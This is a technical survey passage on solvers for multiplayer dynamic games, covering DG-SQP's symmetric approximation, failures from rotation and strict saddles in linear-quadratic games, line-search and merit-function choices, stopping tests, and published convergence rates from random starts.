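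The quadratic program uses a symmetric matrix B, but L is generally not symmetric. DG-SQP therefore builds B by averaging L with its transpose, replacing negative eigenvalues with zero, and adding a small multiple ε of the identity. This makes the program convex, so standard software can solve it and identify the active limits. The program's multipliers become the new estimates of the constraint multipliers.

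The symmetrisation doesn't change where the solver can stop. When the step is zero, the quadratic program's optimality conditions reduce to h + Gᵀμ = 0 together with the feasibility and complementarity conditions on C and μ. These are the game's KKT conditions with the same multipliers for all players. B does not appear in them, so it affects only the solver's path and how fast it converges.

When L is symmetric and positive definite and ε is zero, B equals L and the step is exactly Newton's. This is the case of a potential game, in which one function captures every player's incentives. Otherwise the step approximates Newton's, and Zhu and Borrelli prove linear rather than quadratic convergence. Their theorem assumes smooth costs, dynamics and limits, linearly independent gradients for the active limits, positive multipliers on them, and positive curvature for each player in the directions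 those limits leave open. Under these assumptions, full steps converge linearly to the equilibrium u* if the first plan is close enough to u* and the first matrix B₀ is close enough to L*, the value of L at the equilibrium.

The theorem also needs L* to be invertible along the directions that the active limits leave open. Betty and Sue's heating game, in which every point with u₁ = u₂ is an equilibrium, meets all the other assumptions. Its L is symmetric, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so B₀ can be as close to it as we like. But a run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) stays there instead of reaching (0, 0), however small ε₁ is.

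### How much asymmetry the theorem allows

The condition on B₀ is a restriction on the game as well as on the starting point. Split L* into a symmetric part S = (L* + L*ᵀ)/2 and a skew part A = (L* − L*ᵀ)/2. Since B₀ is symmetric, the skew part of B₀ − L* is −A. Taking the skew part of a matrix can't increase its size (in the usual norms), so

‖B₀ − L*‖ ≥ ‖A‖.

If ‖A‖ is larger than ε₂, no starting matrix qualifies, even if the solver starts exactly at the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't give a value for ε₂. Negative eigenvalues in S and a large ε also increase the distance, and Zhu and Borrelli recommend a large initial ε.

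A two-player game shows that the restriction is real. Take the costs

J₁ = u₁²/2 + k·u₁u₂ and J₂ = u₂²/2 − k·u₁u₂.

Each player's own-curvature is 1, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. The rows of L are (1, k) and (−k, 1), so its symmetric part is the identity. With ε = 0, DG-SQP's full step takes (u₁, u₂) to (−k·u₂, k·u₁), which rotates the plan a quarter turn around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by k. With k = 0.5, each step halves the distance. With k = 1, the plan cycles through the same four points, and with k = 2, the distance doubles at each step, however close the start. Newton's method solves the game in one step for any k.

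For k = 2, the solver converges if it shortens each step to less than 40% of its full length, and a line search can find such a fraction. Setting ε above 1.5 would also make it converge, but DG-SQP lowers ε as it iterates.

The two-step game, in which two players push x towards zero, is a milder case. The skew part of its joint Jacobian has norm 1.31, and full steps with ε = 0 still converge, eventually multiplying the error by about 0.49 per iteration. In an unconstrained game with positive definite S, convergence depends on the largest eigenvalue of S⁻¹A in absolute value, and full steps converge if it is below 1. It is 0.49 here and k in the other game.

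Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, build a solver around this number, which they call γ. Their solver first computes a step from S alone, which without active limits is DG-SQP's step, and then corrects it repeatedly with

S·Δ_new = −R − A·Δ_old,

where R stacks the errors in the KKT conditions and S and A are now the two parts of the whole KKT matrix. They prove that the corrections converge to the exact Newton step if γ is below 1. Each correction is cheap because the solver factorises S only once. The theorem concerns this inner loop, so it gives PDO-Split no more than Newton's method already has.

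Zhang and colleagues also measured γ, which averaged 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ in highway merging and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ in car racing, so in these games a step based on S alone is almost exactly Newton's step. They attribute the larger value in racing to stronger competition. Both values are tiny, probably largely because of how these benchmarks define competition.

In Zhu and Borrelli's 2024 racing tests, for example, each car's cost includes the opponent's final progress minus its own, with a weight on each. The opponent's progress depends only on the opponent's controls, so deleting that term would leave every equilibrium unchanged. The cars interact only through the collision limit, which has the same multiplier for both players and so contributes equally to their rows of L. This makes L symmetric and the game a potential game, although Zhu and Borrelli write that potential games cannot capture direct competition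 of this kind. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how DG-SQP handles asymmetry.

An earlier paper with the same opening title, Zhu and Borrelli (2022), *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, used a cost that does create asymmetry, the arctangent of the gap between the cars. The gap and the arctangent's second derivative both have opposite signs for the two cars, so the coupling between the costs is entirely skew. This coupling is zero when the cars are level and strongest when one leads by about 0.58 units of track length. A proximity penalty can also be asymmetric. If a pedestrian weights closeness ten times as heavily as a driver does, the two off-diagonal blocks of L differ by a factor of ten, and the theorem may not apply even to the crossing.

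## Why is convergence not guaranteed from every starting point?

The convergence theorems in the last two sections assume that the solver starts close to a solution. In single-player optimisation, the standard way to avoid that assumption is to shorten each step until the cost goes down by enough. If the cost is smooth and bounded below, its slope then tends to zero from any starting point. This doesn't work for games in general, because some games have no local equilibrium, the players have no common cost to reduce, and the coupling between them can make a solver circle around an equilibrium or spiral away from it.

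### Games with no local equilibrium

In an example from the first section, one player wants to match the other's number, the other wants to differ, and no local equilibrium exists. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026), in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*, point out that this is still true if both numbers must be between 0 and 1. If the numbers differ, the player who wants to match can move closer, and if they are equal, the other can move away. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) gives a zero-sum example in which one player minimises sin(x + y) over x and the other maximises it over y. The payoff has the same curvature in x as in y, and at the stationary points that curvature is 1 or −1, so either the maximising player is at a local minimum or the minimising player is at a local maximum.

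An equilibrium always exists when players can randomise, the costs are continuous, and the choices are bounded. But *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) cites a game whose only equilibrium requires randomising over infinitely many actions, which a trajectory solver can't return.

The corridor game, in which two people choose sideways offsets a and b, loses its equilibria if one sign changes. Suppose the second person is handing out leaflets and wants to meet the first, so that J₂ = b²/2 − 2exp(−(a−b)²/2), while the first still wants to avoid a meeting. The slopes of both people's costs in their own offsets are then zero only at (0, 0). The second derivative of the first person's cost in a is −1 at that point, so the game has no local equilibrium. But the joint Jacobian there has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 3), and both its eigenvalues are 1, so Newton's method and small gradient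 steps converge to (0, 0) from nearby. A solver that checks only the slopes would wrongly accept this point as an equilibrium.

Even when local equilibria exist, finding one can be hard. Computing an approximate local equilibrium of a smooth multiplayer game with bounded choices is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding an approximate fixed point of a general continuous map, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

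Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek therefore look for a weaker solution, a first-order Nash equilibrium, where each player's slope is zero or would push the player past the edge of the allowed range. At least one always exists if the costs are smooth and the allowed sets are bounded and convex. They show that an existing algorithm, STON'R, reaches one in general-sum games. It scales every variable to lie between 0 and 1, starts with all of them at 0, and satisfies the conditions one variable at a time. It moves along a curve that keeps the earlier conditions satisfied, and drops a condition if the curve would take a variable outside the range from 0 to 1. The proof assumes, among other things, that the direction of this curve is always unique.

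A first-order equilibrium may not be a local equilibrium. In the matching game on the interval from 0 to 1, every pair of equal numbers is a first-order equilibrium. STON'R would stop at its starting point (0, 0), although the player who wants to differ would gain by moving to 1.

### Rotation around an equilibrium

Rotation can defeat a solver even in a game with a single, global equilibrium. Take the costs

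J₁ = a²/2 + 1.5ab and J₂ = b²/2 − 1.5ab.

This is the game on which DG-SQP's full steps diverged, except that the coupling is 1.5 instead of 2. The slopes are a + 1.5b and b − 1.5a, and (0, 0) is again the only equilibrium.

At (1, 1) the costs are 2 and −1, and at the equilibrium both are 0, so player 2's cost has to rise on the way. A line search that accepted only steps that lower both costs would reject the Newton step, which goes straight to the equilibrium. Reducing the sum of the costs works in this game, but in general the plan with the lowest total isn't an equilibrium, because each player ignores the costs it imposes on the others. Solvers therefore measure progress in other ways, such as by the size of the KKT residual.

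Suppose that both players take gradient steps at the same time, each subtracting η times its own slope. The combined step has a part −η(a, b), which points at the equilibrium, and a part 1.5η(−b, a), which is at right angles to it and turns the plan around the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − η)² + (1.5η)² = 1 − 2η + 3.25η²,

which is below 1 only if η is below 2/3.25, or about 0.615. Without the coupling, any η below 2 would work. The best choice is η ≈ 0.308, where each step turns the plan by 34 degrees and removes 17% of the distance.

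| Method, starting from (1, 1) | Distance multiplied by, per round | Distance after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 2.25 (after the first round) | about 4,000 |
| Simultaneous best responses | 1.5 | 82 |
| Gradient steps, η = 0.7 | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| Gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Gradient steps, η = 0.308 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Newton's method | 0 | 0 |

Newton's method takes one step because the slopes are linear and it uses the coupling terms, which the other methods leave out.

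### Iterated best response

In iterated best response, the players take turns solving their own control problems, which requires only single-player software. If the plans stop changing, each is at least locally a best reply to the others, so together they form at least a local equilibrium.

But the plans may not stop changing. In the game above, player 1's best reply is a = −1.5b and player 2's is b = 1.5a, so each round multiplies b by −2.25. From (1, 1), b goes to −2.25, then 5.06, then −11.4, even though each player's reply is optimal at every turn. If the coupling terms are k₁ab and k₂ab, each round multiplies the error by k₁k₂, so the method converges only when this product is between −1 and 1. In the open-loop version of the two-step game, where two players push x towards zero, iterated best response does converge, and each round eventually shrinks the error to about 61% of its previous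 size. Moving only part of the way to the best reply can help. In the rotating game, simultaneous updates converge if each player moves less than 61.5% of the way, because a full best reply there is a gradient step with η = 1.

The same dynamics arise when players don't know that they are in a game. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study players who each fit a single-player model to the shared state and their own actions, and treat everything else as noise. In effect, each player computes a noisy best reply to the others' previous strategies. The strategies converge to the Nash equilibrium if it is stable under best replies. In simulations where it is not, they can oscillate persistently.

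### Counterexamples in linear-quadratic games

Small gradient steps converge in the rotating game, but if both coupling terms are +1.5ab, no step size works. The point (0, 0) is still an equilibrium, since each player's best reply to 0 is 0, but the joint Jacobian has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5. At (0.1, −0.1) the slopes are −0.05 and 0.05, so gradient steps move both players further away. An equilibrium with both positive and negative eigenvalues like this is a strict saddle, and gradient play almost never converges to it.

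Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, looked for strict saddles in infinite-horizon LQ games. Each player uses a fixed linear rule and adjusts its gains by gradient descent on its own cost, a method called gradient play. The paper proves that every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium, so gradient play can't fail by converging to a false solution. It also proves that if an equilibrium is a strict saddle, the nearby starting points from which gradient play converges to it have zero volume, so gradient play from a random nearby start almost surely won't converge to it.

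Mazumdar and colleagues tested how often the equilibrium is a strict saddle in games with two players, a two-dimensional state and one control each. For each setting of three cost and control parameters, they drew 1,000 dynamics matrices with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium, and checked the eigenvalues there. Between 0% and 25% of the games had a strict saddle, depending on the setting. They report at least 5% throughout two of their three parameter sweeps and none in the third. The three sweeps share a setting, so these results conflict unless the sampled values missed it. In two of the saddle games, they also ran gradient play from within 0.25 of the equilibrium, and it settled into a cycle. The average of the gains over the cycle also differed from the equilibrium.

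Zero-sum LQ games can't have strict saddles of this kind. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global convergence for methods in which one player leads and the other follows.

Salizzoni and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which gradient descent finds an equilibrium and the Riccati recursion does not. They ran the backward recursion on random games with random terminal costs. The text gives 10,000 games for each combination of state dimension and number of players, but a figure caption gives 100,000. The recursion always converged with a one-dimensional state, and converged less often as the dimension grew. In one game with three players and a two-dimensional state, the gains kept oscillating, although gradient descent found an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. That equilibrium satisfies the recursion's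 equations, but the recursion moves away from it.

### What carries over to trajectory solvers

The recursion in Salizzoni and colleagues' experiment runs over time steps, while a trajectory solver iterates over whole plans. For a 50-step game, the solver runs the recursion for 50 steps. If each stage has a unique solution, the result is the exact feedback equilibrium of that LQ game, whether or not the gains have converged. However, because the gains oscillate, the first control can depend on the length of the horizon.

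Newton's method converges locally to any stationary point with an invertible joint Jacobian, whatever the signs of its eigenvalues, so the saddle result doesn't apply to it. With both coupling terms at +1.5ab, Newton's method still reaches (0, 0) in one step.

But solvers often regularise that matrix by adding a multiple λ of the identity. Near an equilibrium, each step then multiplies the error component for each eigenvalue μ of the joint Jacobian by λ/(λ + μ). For μ = −0.5 and λ = 1, that component doubles at every step, and the solver converges only if λ is below 0.25. A Newton-type solver with a large fixed λ therefore avoids the same equilibria as gradient play.

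*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni et al., 2024) tested how much of the failure comes from the gradient update. Its policy iteration evaluates every player's current rules, then computes all the new rules together from one stacked system, as an iterative LQ solver does. Its Gauss-Newton method computes each player's new rule against the other players' old ones. The paper also tested natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the state covariance. The table shows how many of 1,000 random games each method solved, starting from zero gains.

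| Method | Solved, two players | Solved, four players |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | 960 | 945 |
| Gauss-Newton | 880 | 8 |
| Natural policy gradient | 5 | 0 |

Policy iteration took seven iterations on average, while Gauss-Newton took 161 with two players. The drop from 880 to 8 suggests that independent updates work poorly with more players. The natural policy gradient results are less informative because the method used one fixed step size, and Guan and colleagues note that tuning might improve it. They counted a run as successful only if it reached the equilibrium found by the Riccati recursion, so some of policy iteration's 40 to 55 failures may be games where the recursion didn't converge or the two methods found different equilibria. No theorem supports these results. *Nash equilibria for linear quadratic discrete-time dynamic games* (Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, 2024) proposes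 four related algorithms and gives only local convergence criteria.

### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function P has the same gradient with respect to each player's controls as that player's cost. A solver can then minimise P with an ordinary line search, and any local minimum of P is a local Nash equilibrium. Without constraints, a smooth game has a potential if its joint Jacobian is symmetric everywhere.

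The corridor game has the potential P = a²/2 + b²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2). Newton's method started from (0.2, −0.2) ended at (0, 0), where the two people collide. Small gradient descent steps on P from the same start lead to the equilibrium at (0.833, −0.833). They reach (0, 0) only if a = b at the start.

The open-loop crossing game is also a potential game if the two players in each pair put the same weight on their proximity penalty, since each player's other costs depend only on that player's own motion. If a pedestrian instead weights closeness ten times as heavily as a driver does, dividing the pedestrian's whole cost by ten makes the weights equal without changing anyone's preferences. With three or more players, there may be no set of scaling factors that makes the weights equal for every pair.

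Rescaling the players' costs cannot give the rotating game a potential, because its coupling terms have opposite signs, as in a chase. Even when a game has a potential P, descent on P can miss an equilibrium. If both coupling terms are +1.5ab, then P = a²/2 + b²/2 + 1.5ab decreases without limit along a = −b, so descent along that line moves away from the equilibrium at (0, 0).

### Strongly monotone games

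A game is strongly monotone if the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of its joint Jacobian are everywhere at least some m > 0. Simultaneous gradient steps then converge from any starting point if the step size η is below 2m/M², where M is an upper bound on how fast the slopes can change. In the rotating game, m = 1 and M² = 3.25, so the limit is again 0.615.

Bemporad (2026) notes in *Towards A Goldfarb-Idnani Variant for Strongly Monotone Linear-Quadratic Games* that a strongly monotone game with quadratic costs and satisfiable linear shared limits has exactly one equilibrium where all players have the same multipliers on those limits. Strong monotonicity therefore excludes the corridor, where people can pass on either side. It also excludes any game where a proximity penalty gives a player's cost negative curvature in that player's own decisions.

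Strong monotonicity doesn't make every algorithm converge. For example, iterated best response diverges on the rotating game, which is strongly monotone. Bemporad adapts an active-set method that always finishes on single-player quadratic programs, because an objective rises at each step and so no active set can recur. A game has no such objective, and Bemporad gives no convergence guarantee, although the solver succeeded on every random test problem.

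### The n-sided PL condition

Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, use a weaker condition, which they name after Polyak and Łojasiewicz. It requires, for every player i and every plan,

‖∂Jᵢ/∂uᵢ‖² ≥ 2μᵢ (Jᵢ − the lowest Jᵢ that player i could reach alone), with μᵢ > 0.

The slope of a player's cost with respect to its own strategy is then zero only where that player can't lower its cost by changing its strategy alone, so every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium. The costs needn't be convex, and there may be several equilibria.

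The condition doesn't guarantee that plain gradient steps converge. It holds for the game with both coupling terms at +1.5ab and for infinite-horizon LQ games with bounded gains, the type in which Mazumdar and colleagues found cycles. Chao and Etesami therefore track the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, which is zero only at an equilibrium. Their adaptive method corrects each player's gradient so that this sum tends to fall. At (0.1, −0.1) in the +1.5ab game, the correction reverses the gradient step and moves both players towards (0, 0). Computing the correction requires every player's best reply at each iteration. The proof gives a linear rate in two of the method's three cases. In the third, the sum is only guaranteed not to rise, unless it satisfies a further condition of the same type.

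The theory assumes that an equilibrium exists and that the players have no constraints, so it doesn't cover hard collision limits. It also excludes games in which a player's cost has a local maximum, or a local minimum that isn't global, in that player's own controls. A driver who can pass an obstacle on either side usually has such a cost.

### LQ games with enough noise

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, prove that natural policy gradient converges at a linear rate in LQ games with a finite horizon and random disturbances, assuming a unique equilibrium, a small enough step size and a lower bound on the noise. Let σ be the smallest variance, in any direction of the state, of either the disturbances or the starting state (measured around zero). The bound requires σ⁵, divided by the size of the state's accumulated covariance, to exceed a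 quantity that grows with the number of players, the horizon, the strength of the controls and the players' costs.

Multiplying the covariances of the disturbances and the starting state by the same factor does not make the condition easier to meet, because the costs grow too and both sides scale equally. The condition is easier to meet when noise reaches every direction of the state, the horizon is short and the controls are weak. It is still very strict. Hambly and colleagues offer a two-player, two-step game as an example that meets it, but with the published numbers the left side is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the right side about 2 × 10⁻³.

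The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulations the method converged with less noise than the theorem requires. They also ran it on a finite-horizon version of Mazumdar and colleagues' games, where it reached the equilibrium when the starting rules and step sizes were suitable.

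## How does a solver choose its step and decide when to stop?

At each iteration, a solver chooses a direction in which to change the joint plan, then how far to move. Because the players have no common cost to reduce, some solvers check another quantity, such as the size of the players' cost gradients, while others keep every step short without a check.

### Short steps and summed costs

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a small fixed step size η that isn't tied to any measured quantity, so their iterative LQ solver can settle at any of its fixed points, whether or not that point is an equilibrium. As alternatives, they suggest decaying η over the iterations or shortening each step until the new trajectory is close to the old one. Both limit how far the plan moves, but neither checks whether the move was an improvement.

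Khakpour and colleagues' solver searches for a step size by trying η = 0.5, 0.25 and so on down to 1/32. It takes the first value for which the simulation stays finite, the sum of the players' costs doesn't rise, and the largest change in the state grows no more than fivefold. If no value works, it multiplies a regularisation term by ten and solves the LQ game again. If that doesn't help either, it counts the run as stalled and returns the best plan it has found.

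A rule that accepts a step only if it lowers the players' summed cost can keep a solver from reaching an equilibrium. In the two-step game, where two players push x from 18 towards zero, the summed cost is 81.2 at the open-loop equilibrium and 83.25 at the feedback equilibrium. An iterative LQ solver looks for the feedback equilibrium, but if it starts at the open-loop plan, every step straight towards that equilibrium raises the sum, so the rule rejects them all.

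### Backtracking on the size of the slopes

ALGAMES checks the players' first-order conditions instead of their costs. Let G stack the slopes of all the players' augmented Lagrangians and the errors in the dynamics. Le Cleac'h and colleagues start with the full Newton step, η = 1, and shorten it until

‖G(new)‖₁ < (1 − ηβ)‖G(old)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and β is a constant between 0 and ½. If G were linear, an exact Newton step of length η would multiply this norm by 1 − η, so a short enough step always passes. ALGAMES only approximates the Newton step, which weakens that argument.

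G is also zero at points where a player's cost is at a maximum, such as (0, 0) in the corridor game, where two people walk straight at each other. The norm can also have a local minimum that is not zero. Suppose the first person in the corridor prefers an offset of 0.8 and the second prefers −0.8, so that their costs are

J₁ = (a − 0.8)²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2) and J₂ = (b + 0.8)²/2 + 2exp(−(a−b)²/2).

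The only stationary point is an equilibrium at about (1.14, −1.14). If both people start on the wrong side, at (−1, 1), and the solver halves rejected steps, a goes from −1 to −0.52, −0.43, −0.39 and −0.405. Near (−0.404, 0.404), each person's slope still has size 0.038, but every nearby plan has larger slopes and the joint Jacobian is singular. From there the solver takes smaller and smaller steps unless a long trial step happens to land near the equilibrium.

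Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe similar failures in simulated highway merging. The solver's first guess gives the cars no control input, so a car at the back can drive through the one in front. The road boundaries make it hard to separate the two paths, and the solver gets stuck with the cars overlapping. They suggest starting several runs in parallel from random controls.

### DG-SQP's merit function

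Zhu and Borrelli use a merit function for DG-SQP that combines the slopes with the violation of the limits:

½‖g‖² + w·(sum of all violations).

Here g stacks the slopes of the players' Lagrangians. If the plan violates a limit, a short step reduces the violations to first order, so the solver can make the weight w large enough for the step to reduce the total. If the plan satisfies every limit, the solver sets w to zero, and the total depends only on g.

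In that case the merit function may rise however short the step is. Suppose no limit is active. The quadratic program chooses the step p so that Bp = −g, where B is the symmetric matrix that stands in for the true joint Jacobian L. But the slopes actually change at the rate Lp, which equals −g + (L − B)p. The merit function therefore changes at the rate

−‖g‖² + gᵀ(L − B)p.

The first term is negative unless the slopes are zero. The second term measures the error of the symmetric approximation, and it can be positive and larger in magnitude than the first.

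The costs J₁ = u₁²/2 + 4u₁u₂ and J₂ = 2u₂² − 4u₁u₂ have only one equilibrium, (0, 0). At (0, 0.25), the slope of each player's cost with respect to their own control is 1. Newton's step reaches the equilibrium, but DG-SQP's step without regularisation is (−1, −0.25). After a fraction η of that step, the slopes are 1 − 2η and 1 + 3η, and the sum of their squares is 2 + 2η + 13η². This is above the starting value of 2 for every positive η, so a line search that requires the sum to decrease rejects every step length.

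Asymmetry alone doesn't cause this. If the term 2u₂² were u₂²/2, both players would have the same own-curvature and the error (L − B)p would be perpendicular to g, so a short enough step would always reduce the merit function. In the original example, short steps reduce the merit function from every point except the equilibrium if the regularisation ε, the multiple of the identity that DG-SQP adds to B, is above about 0.86.

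### Relaxed steps

Zhu and Borrelli noted in 2022 that a line search on this kind of merit function can also lead to poor local minima that aren't equilibria. They therefore use a watchdog rule, which lets the merit function rise temporarily. The solver takes up to a fixed number of full steps without checking the merit function. After that, or when a step is too large, it runs an ordinary line search that requires the merit function to decrease. It stores each plan that passes as a checkpoint, and if a later line search fails, it returns to a checkpoint and searches from there.

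Zhu and Borrelli tested the merit function and the watchdog rule separately on 100 random starts of a two-car race on an L-shaped track. DG-SQP converged in 94 runs. When they replaced the merit function with the sum of the players' costs plus a penalty for violations, it converged in 89. When they required the merit function to fall at every iteration, it converged in 35.

The relaxed steps mattered more than the merit function in this test. The version that used the summed cost did well even though, if the two cars weight progress equally, the progress terms cancel and leave only control effort and the penalty. However, the joint Jacobian in these racing games is symmetric, so the test doesn't cover cases where asymmetry makes the merit function rise. Runs also counted as converged if they met the KKT conditions, without a check of curvature.

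### How much regularisation to add

DG-SQP starts with a large ε and multiplies it by a constant between 0 and 1 after each step that passes the line search. It leaves ε unchanged after a relaxed step, since the solver may later undo that step. Zhu and Borrelli tried initial values from 0 to 1,000 and several decay rates, again with 100 starts each. No run converged with ε = 0. With a constant ε, only one nonzero value gave a nontrivial success rate. With decay, more than 80% of runs succeeded across a fairly wide range of settings.

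A likely reason for the complete failure at ε = 0 is that the quadratic program then has no curvature in the directions where DG-SQP has removed negative curvature, so only the limits bound the step.

Zhang and Tsiotras' inertia-corrected solver takes full steps without a line search, so it controls its step only through regularisation. When a player's curvature isn't positive in every direction open to that player, the solver adds a multiple of the identity, called the shift, to that player's curvature matrix. It uses binary search to find a shift close to the smallest one that makes the curvature positive in those directions. Searching a range of 100 to an accuracy of 0.01 takes at most 14 trial factorisations, which need little computation because the matrix's pattern of zeros stays the same.

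The usual alternative is to multiply the shift by ten until it is large enough, which can make it almost ten times larger than necessary. If the shift is much larger than the curvature, the step is roughly the slope divided by the shift, and Newton's method becomes slow gradient descent.

But the smallest sufficient shift isn't always the best. In the original corridor game, each person's own-curvature at (0, 0) is −1, so a shift just above 1 is enough to make it positive. This changes the rows of the joint Jacobian from (−1, 2) and (2, −1) to roughly (0, 2) and (2, 0). Near (0, 0), each full step then swaps the two people's offsets and halves them, so the solver converges to the collision. With a shift of 10, the distance between them would grow by 43% per step. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that their correction repels such false solutions only if the coupling between players is weak, and here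 it is twice as large in magnitude as the own-curvature. Their solver would flag the point in a final curvature check.

### A filter with two measures

CPS, the interior-point solver by Zhang and Tsiotras, avoids choosing a weight w by keeping two numbers apart. V is the total violation of the dynamics and limits. D adds up the slopes and the complementarity error, measured against the current target τ. The solver first caps the step so that the slacks and multipliers stay positive. Then it accepts the new plan if

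D_new < D − cV or V_new < (1 − c)V,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, V = 2 and D = 1, the new plan needs D below 0.8 or V below 1.8. A plan with V = 1.7 and D = 50 would pass.

To keep the solver from cycling, CPS stores pairs of V and D in a list called a filter. If a plan passes only because V improved, CPS adds the old pair to the filter and later rejects any plan that improves neither number in that pair. In the example, it would reject a plan with V = 3 and D = 2. But CPS also lowers τ at every iteration, so old values of D refer to a slightly different problem.

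Neither V nor D has to fall at every step. Both are also zero at a KKT point where a player's cost is at a maximum. CPS modifies its search direction to avoid such points, but this can fail when players compete strongly. If V is zero, the rule accepts any decrease in D, however small, so the solver can keep taking steps while making very little progress.

### What the stopping tests rule out

| Test | Published thresholds | What it rules out | What can still pass |
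|---|---|---|---|
| Change between successive trajectories | 0.01 (Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, Khakpour and colleagues) | Large steps and wide oscillation | A plan that is still improving slowly, or a stuck line search |
| KKT residual | 0.01 (Le Cleac'h and colleagues), 0.0001 (Zhang and Tsiotras) | Clearly nonzero slopes and errors in the dynamics | A maximum or saddle of a player's cost |
| Constraint violation | 0.001 (Le Cleac'h and colleagues), 0.0001 (Zhu and Borrelli) | Plans that break the limits | Any plan within the limits, however costly |
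| Complementarity | 0.0001 (Zhu and Borrelli) | Multipliers on limits that aren't active | A maximum or saddle of a player's cost |
| Iteration limit | 30 (Zhang and Tsiotras), 100 (Khakpour and colleagues) | Endless runs | Any plan |

A small step can make the first test pass too early. Suppose each iteration shrinks the error e, the distance to the solver's fixed point, to (1 − η)e. The change between successive plans is then ηe, so a solver that stops when the change is below a tolerance δ stops as soon as e is below δ/η. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 metres, a car's planned position could still be almost a metre off, and reducing the error to 0.01 metres would take about 460 more iterations. This general calculation is not evidence that any published run stopped early.

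A small step size η can make the change between iterations small even when the solver is far from a solution, and strong regularisation has the same effect. If each iteration closes only 8% of the gap, the error is about 12 times the change. A solver can correct for a small η by dividing the change by η.

Khakpour and colleagues require the change in trajectory to stay small for three iterations in a row, which barely helps, because a slow solver changes the trajectory by almost the same amount each time. Their second condition, that the summed cost changes by less than one part in a million, is much stricter. In the two-step game with η = 0.01, starting from zero controls, the trajectory test alone could stop with the final x off by nearly 1, while the cost test would continue until x was within about 0.0014. The cost test works here because the summed cost has a slope at the equilibrium.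 It would be weaker on a single player's cost, which is flat at its minimum.

The KKT residual doesn't depend on how fast the solver is moving. A test on it would reject the stuck corridor run, for example, because the two slopes add up to 0.076. But the residual's size depends on the units of the costs, so dividing every cost by 1,000 makes the test 1,000 times easier to pass. If the joint Jacobian is nearly singular, the plan can also have a large error even when the residual is small. CPS measures complementarity against τ, so while τ is positive, a residual of zero doesn't mean the exact KKT conditions hold.

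*NashOpt* (2025) is a Python library that looks for generalized equilibria by minimising the KKT errors with least squares. Its documentation describes the result as heuristic unless the game meets extra conditions, and recommends checking each player's best response separately.

Constraint violation is the weakest test of optimality. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared the speed of ALGAMES and the iterative LQ solver, they stopped both solvers on this test alone. The times therefore measure how quickly each solver satisfied the constraints, not how quickly it reached an equilibrium.

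Checking complementarity catches errors that checking only the slopes and the limits would miss. For example, suppose two people have costs a²/2 and b²/2 and must keep a − b ≥ −1. At (0.5, −0.5), with a common multiplier of 0.5, both Lagrangian slopes are zero and the limit holds, since a − b = 1. DG-SQP's merit function is therefore zero, although each person could lower their cost by moving to 0. Written as b − a − 1 ≤ 0, the limit has a value of −2 at this point. Multiplying that by 0.5 gives −1 instead of the required 0, so the complementarity test rejects the point.

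Among runs that hit the iteration limit, Khakpour and colleagues separate those that were still improving from those that had stalled or diverged. More iterations could help only the first group.

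## How often do the solvers converge in published tests?

Researchers estimate how often a solver converges by running it many times from random starts and counting the runs that pass its stopping test, because no theorem gives the chance of convergence from an ordinary starting guess. Published success rates range from over 99% for three cars merging on a road to about 1% for two cars racing around tight bends.

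### Three people in a hallway

In 2019, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested their iterative LQ solver on a game in which three people want to swap places in a narrow hallway. Each person is penalized for coming within 1 m of another and for straying more than 0.75 m from the centre line. Three people side by side would need 2 m, but these limits leave only 1.5 m, so at least one has to yield to avoid a penalty. The game has 12 state variables and lasts 10 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds.

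Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran the solver from 500 random sets of initial strategies, which were sinusoidal control sequences. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the trajectories that converged had settled to within 0.01 well before the end. Six runs did not converge, and the researchers replaced them with runs from new random starts. Nearly all the other runs fell into three groups, in each of which one or more players accepted a slightly higher cost to let the others through. Five runs fitted none of the groups, and in those the players came within 0.5 m of each other.

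Those five runs still count as converged, because the test checks only whether the trajectory has settled. Anyone who needs the full 1 m would count 11 bad runs instead of 6, which raises the failure rate from 1.2% to 2.2%. Because the failed runs were replaced, there were at least 506 starts. The replacement hardly matters here, since failures were rare and their number was published. But if a solver failed half the time and its developers replaced the failures without mentioning it, plots of its 500 converged trajectories would look just as good.

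### From a count to a range

Six failures in 500 starts give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.6% for the true failure rate. Another 500 starts would have given a somewhat different count, so the interval includes every rate at which six failures would not be surprising. At a true rate of 0.44%, only 2.5% of such studies would have six or more failures, and at 2.6%, only 2.5% would have six or fewer.

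A solver that never fails in a test may still fail sometimes. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100 this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 100 successes from 100 starts cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3%. In general, n runs without a failure rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence.

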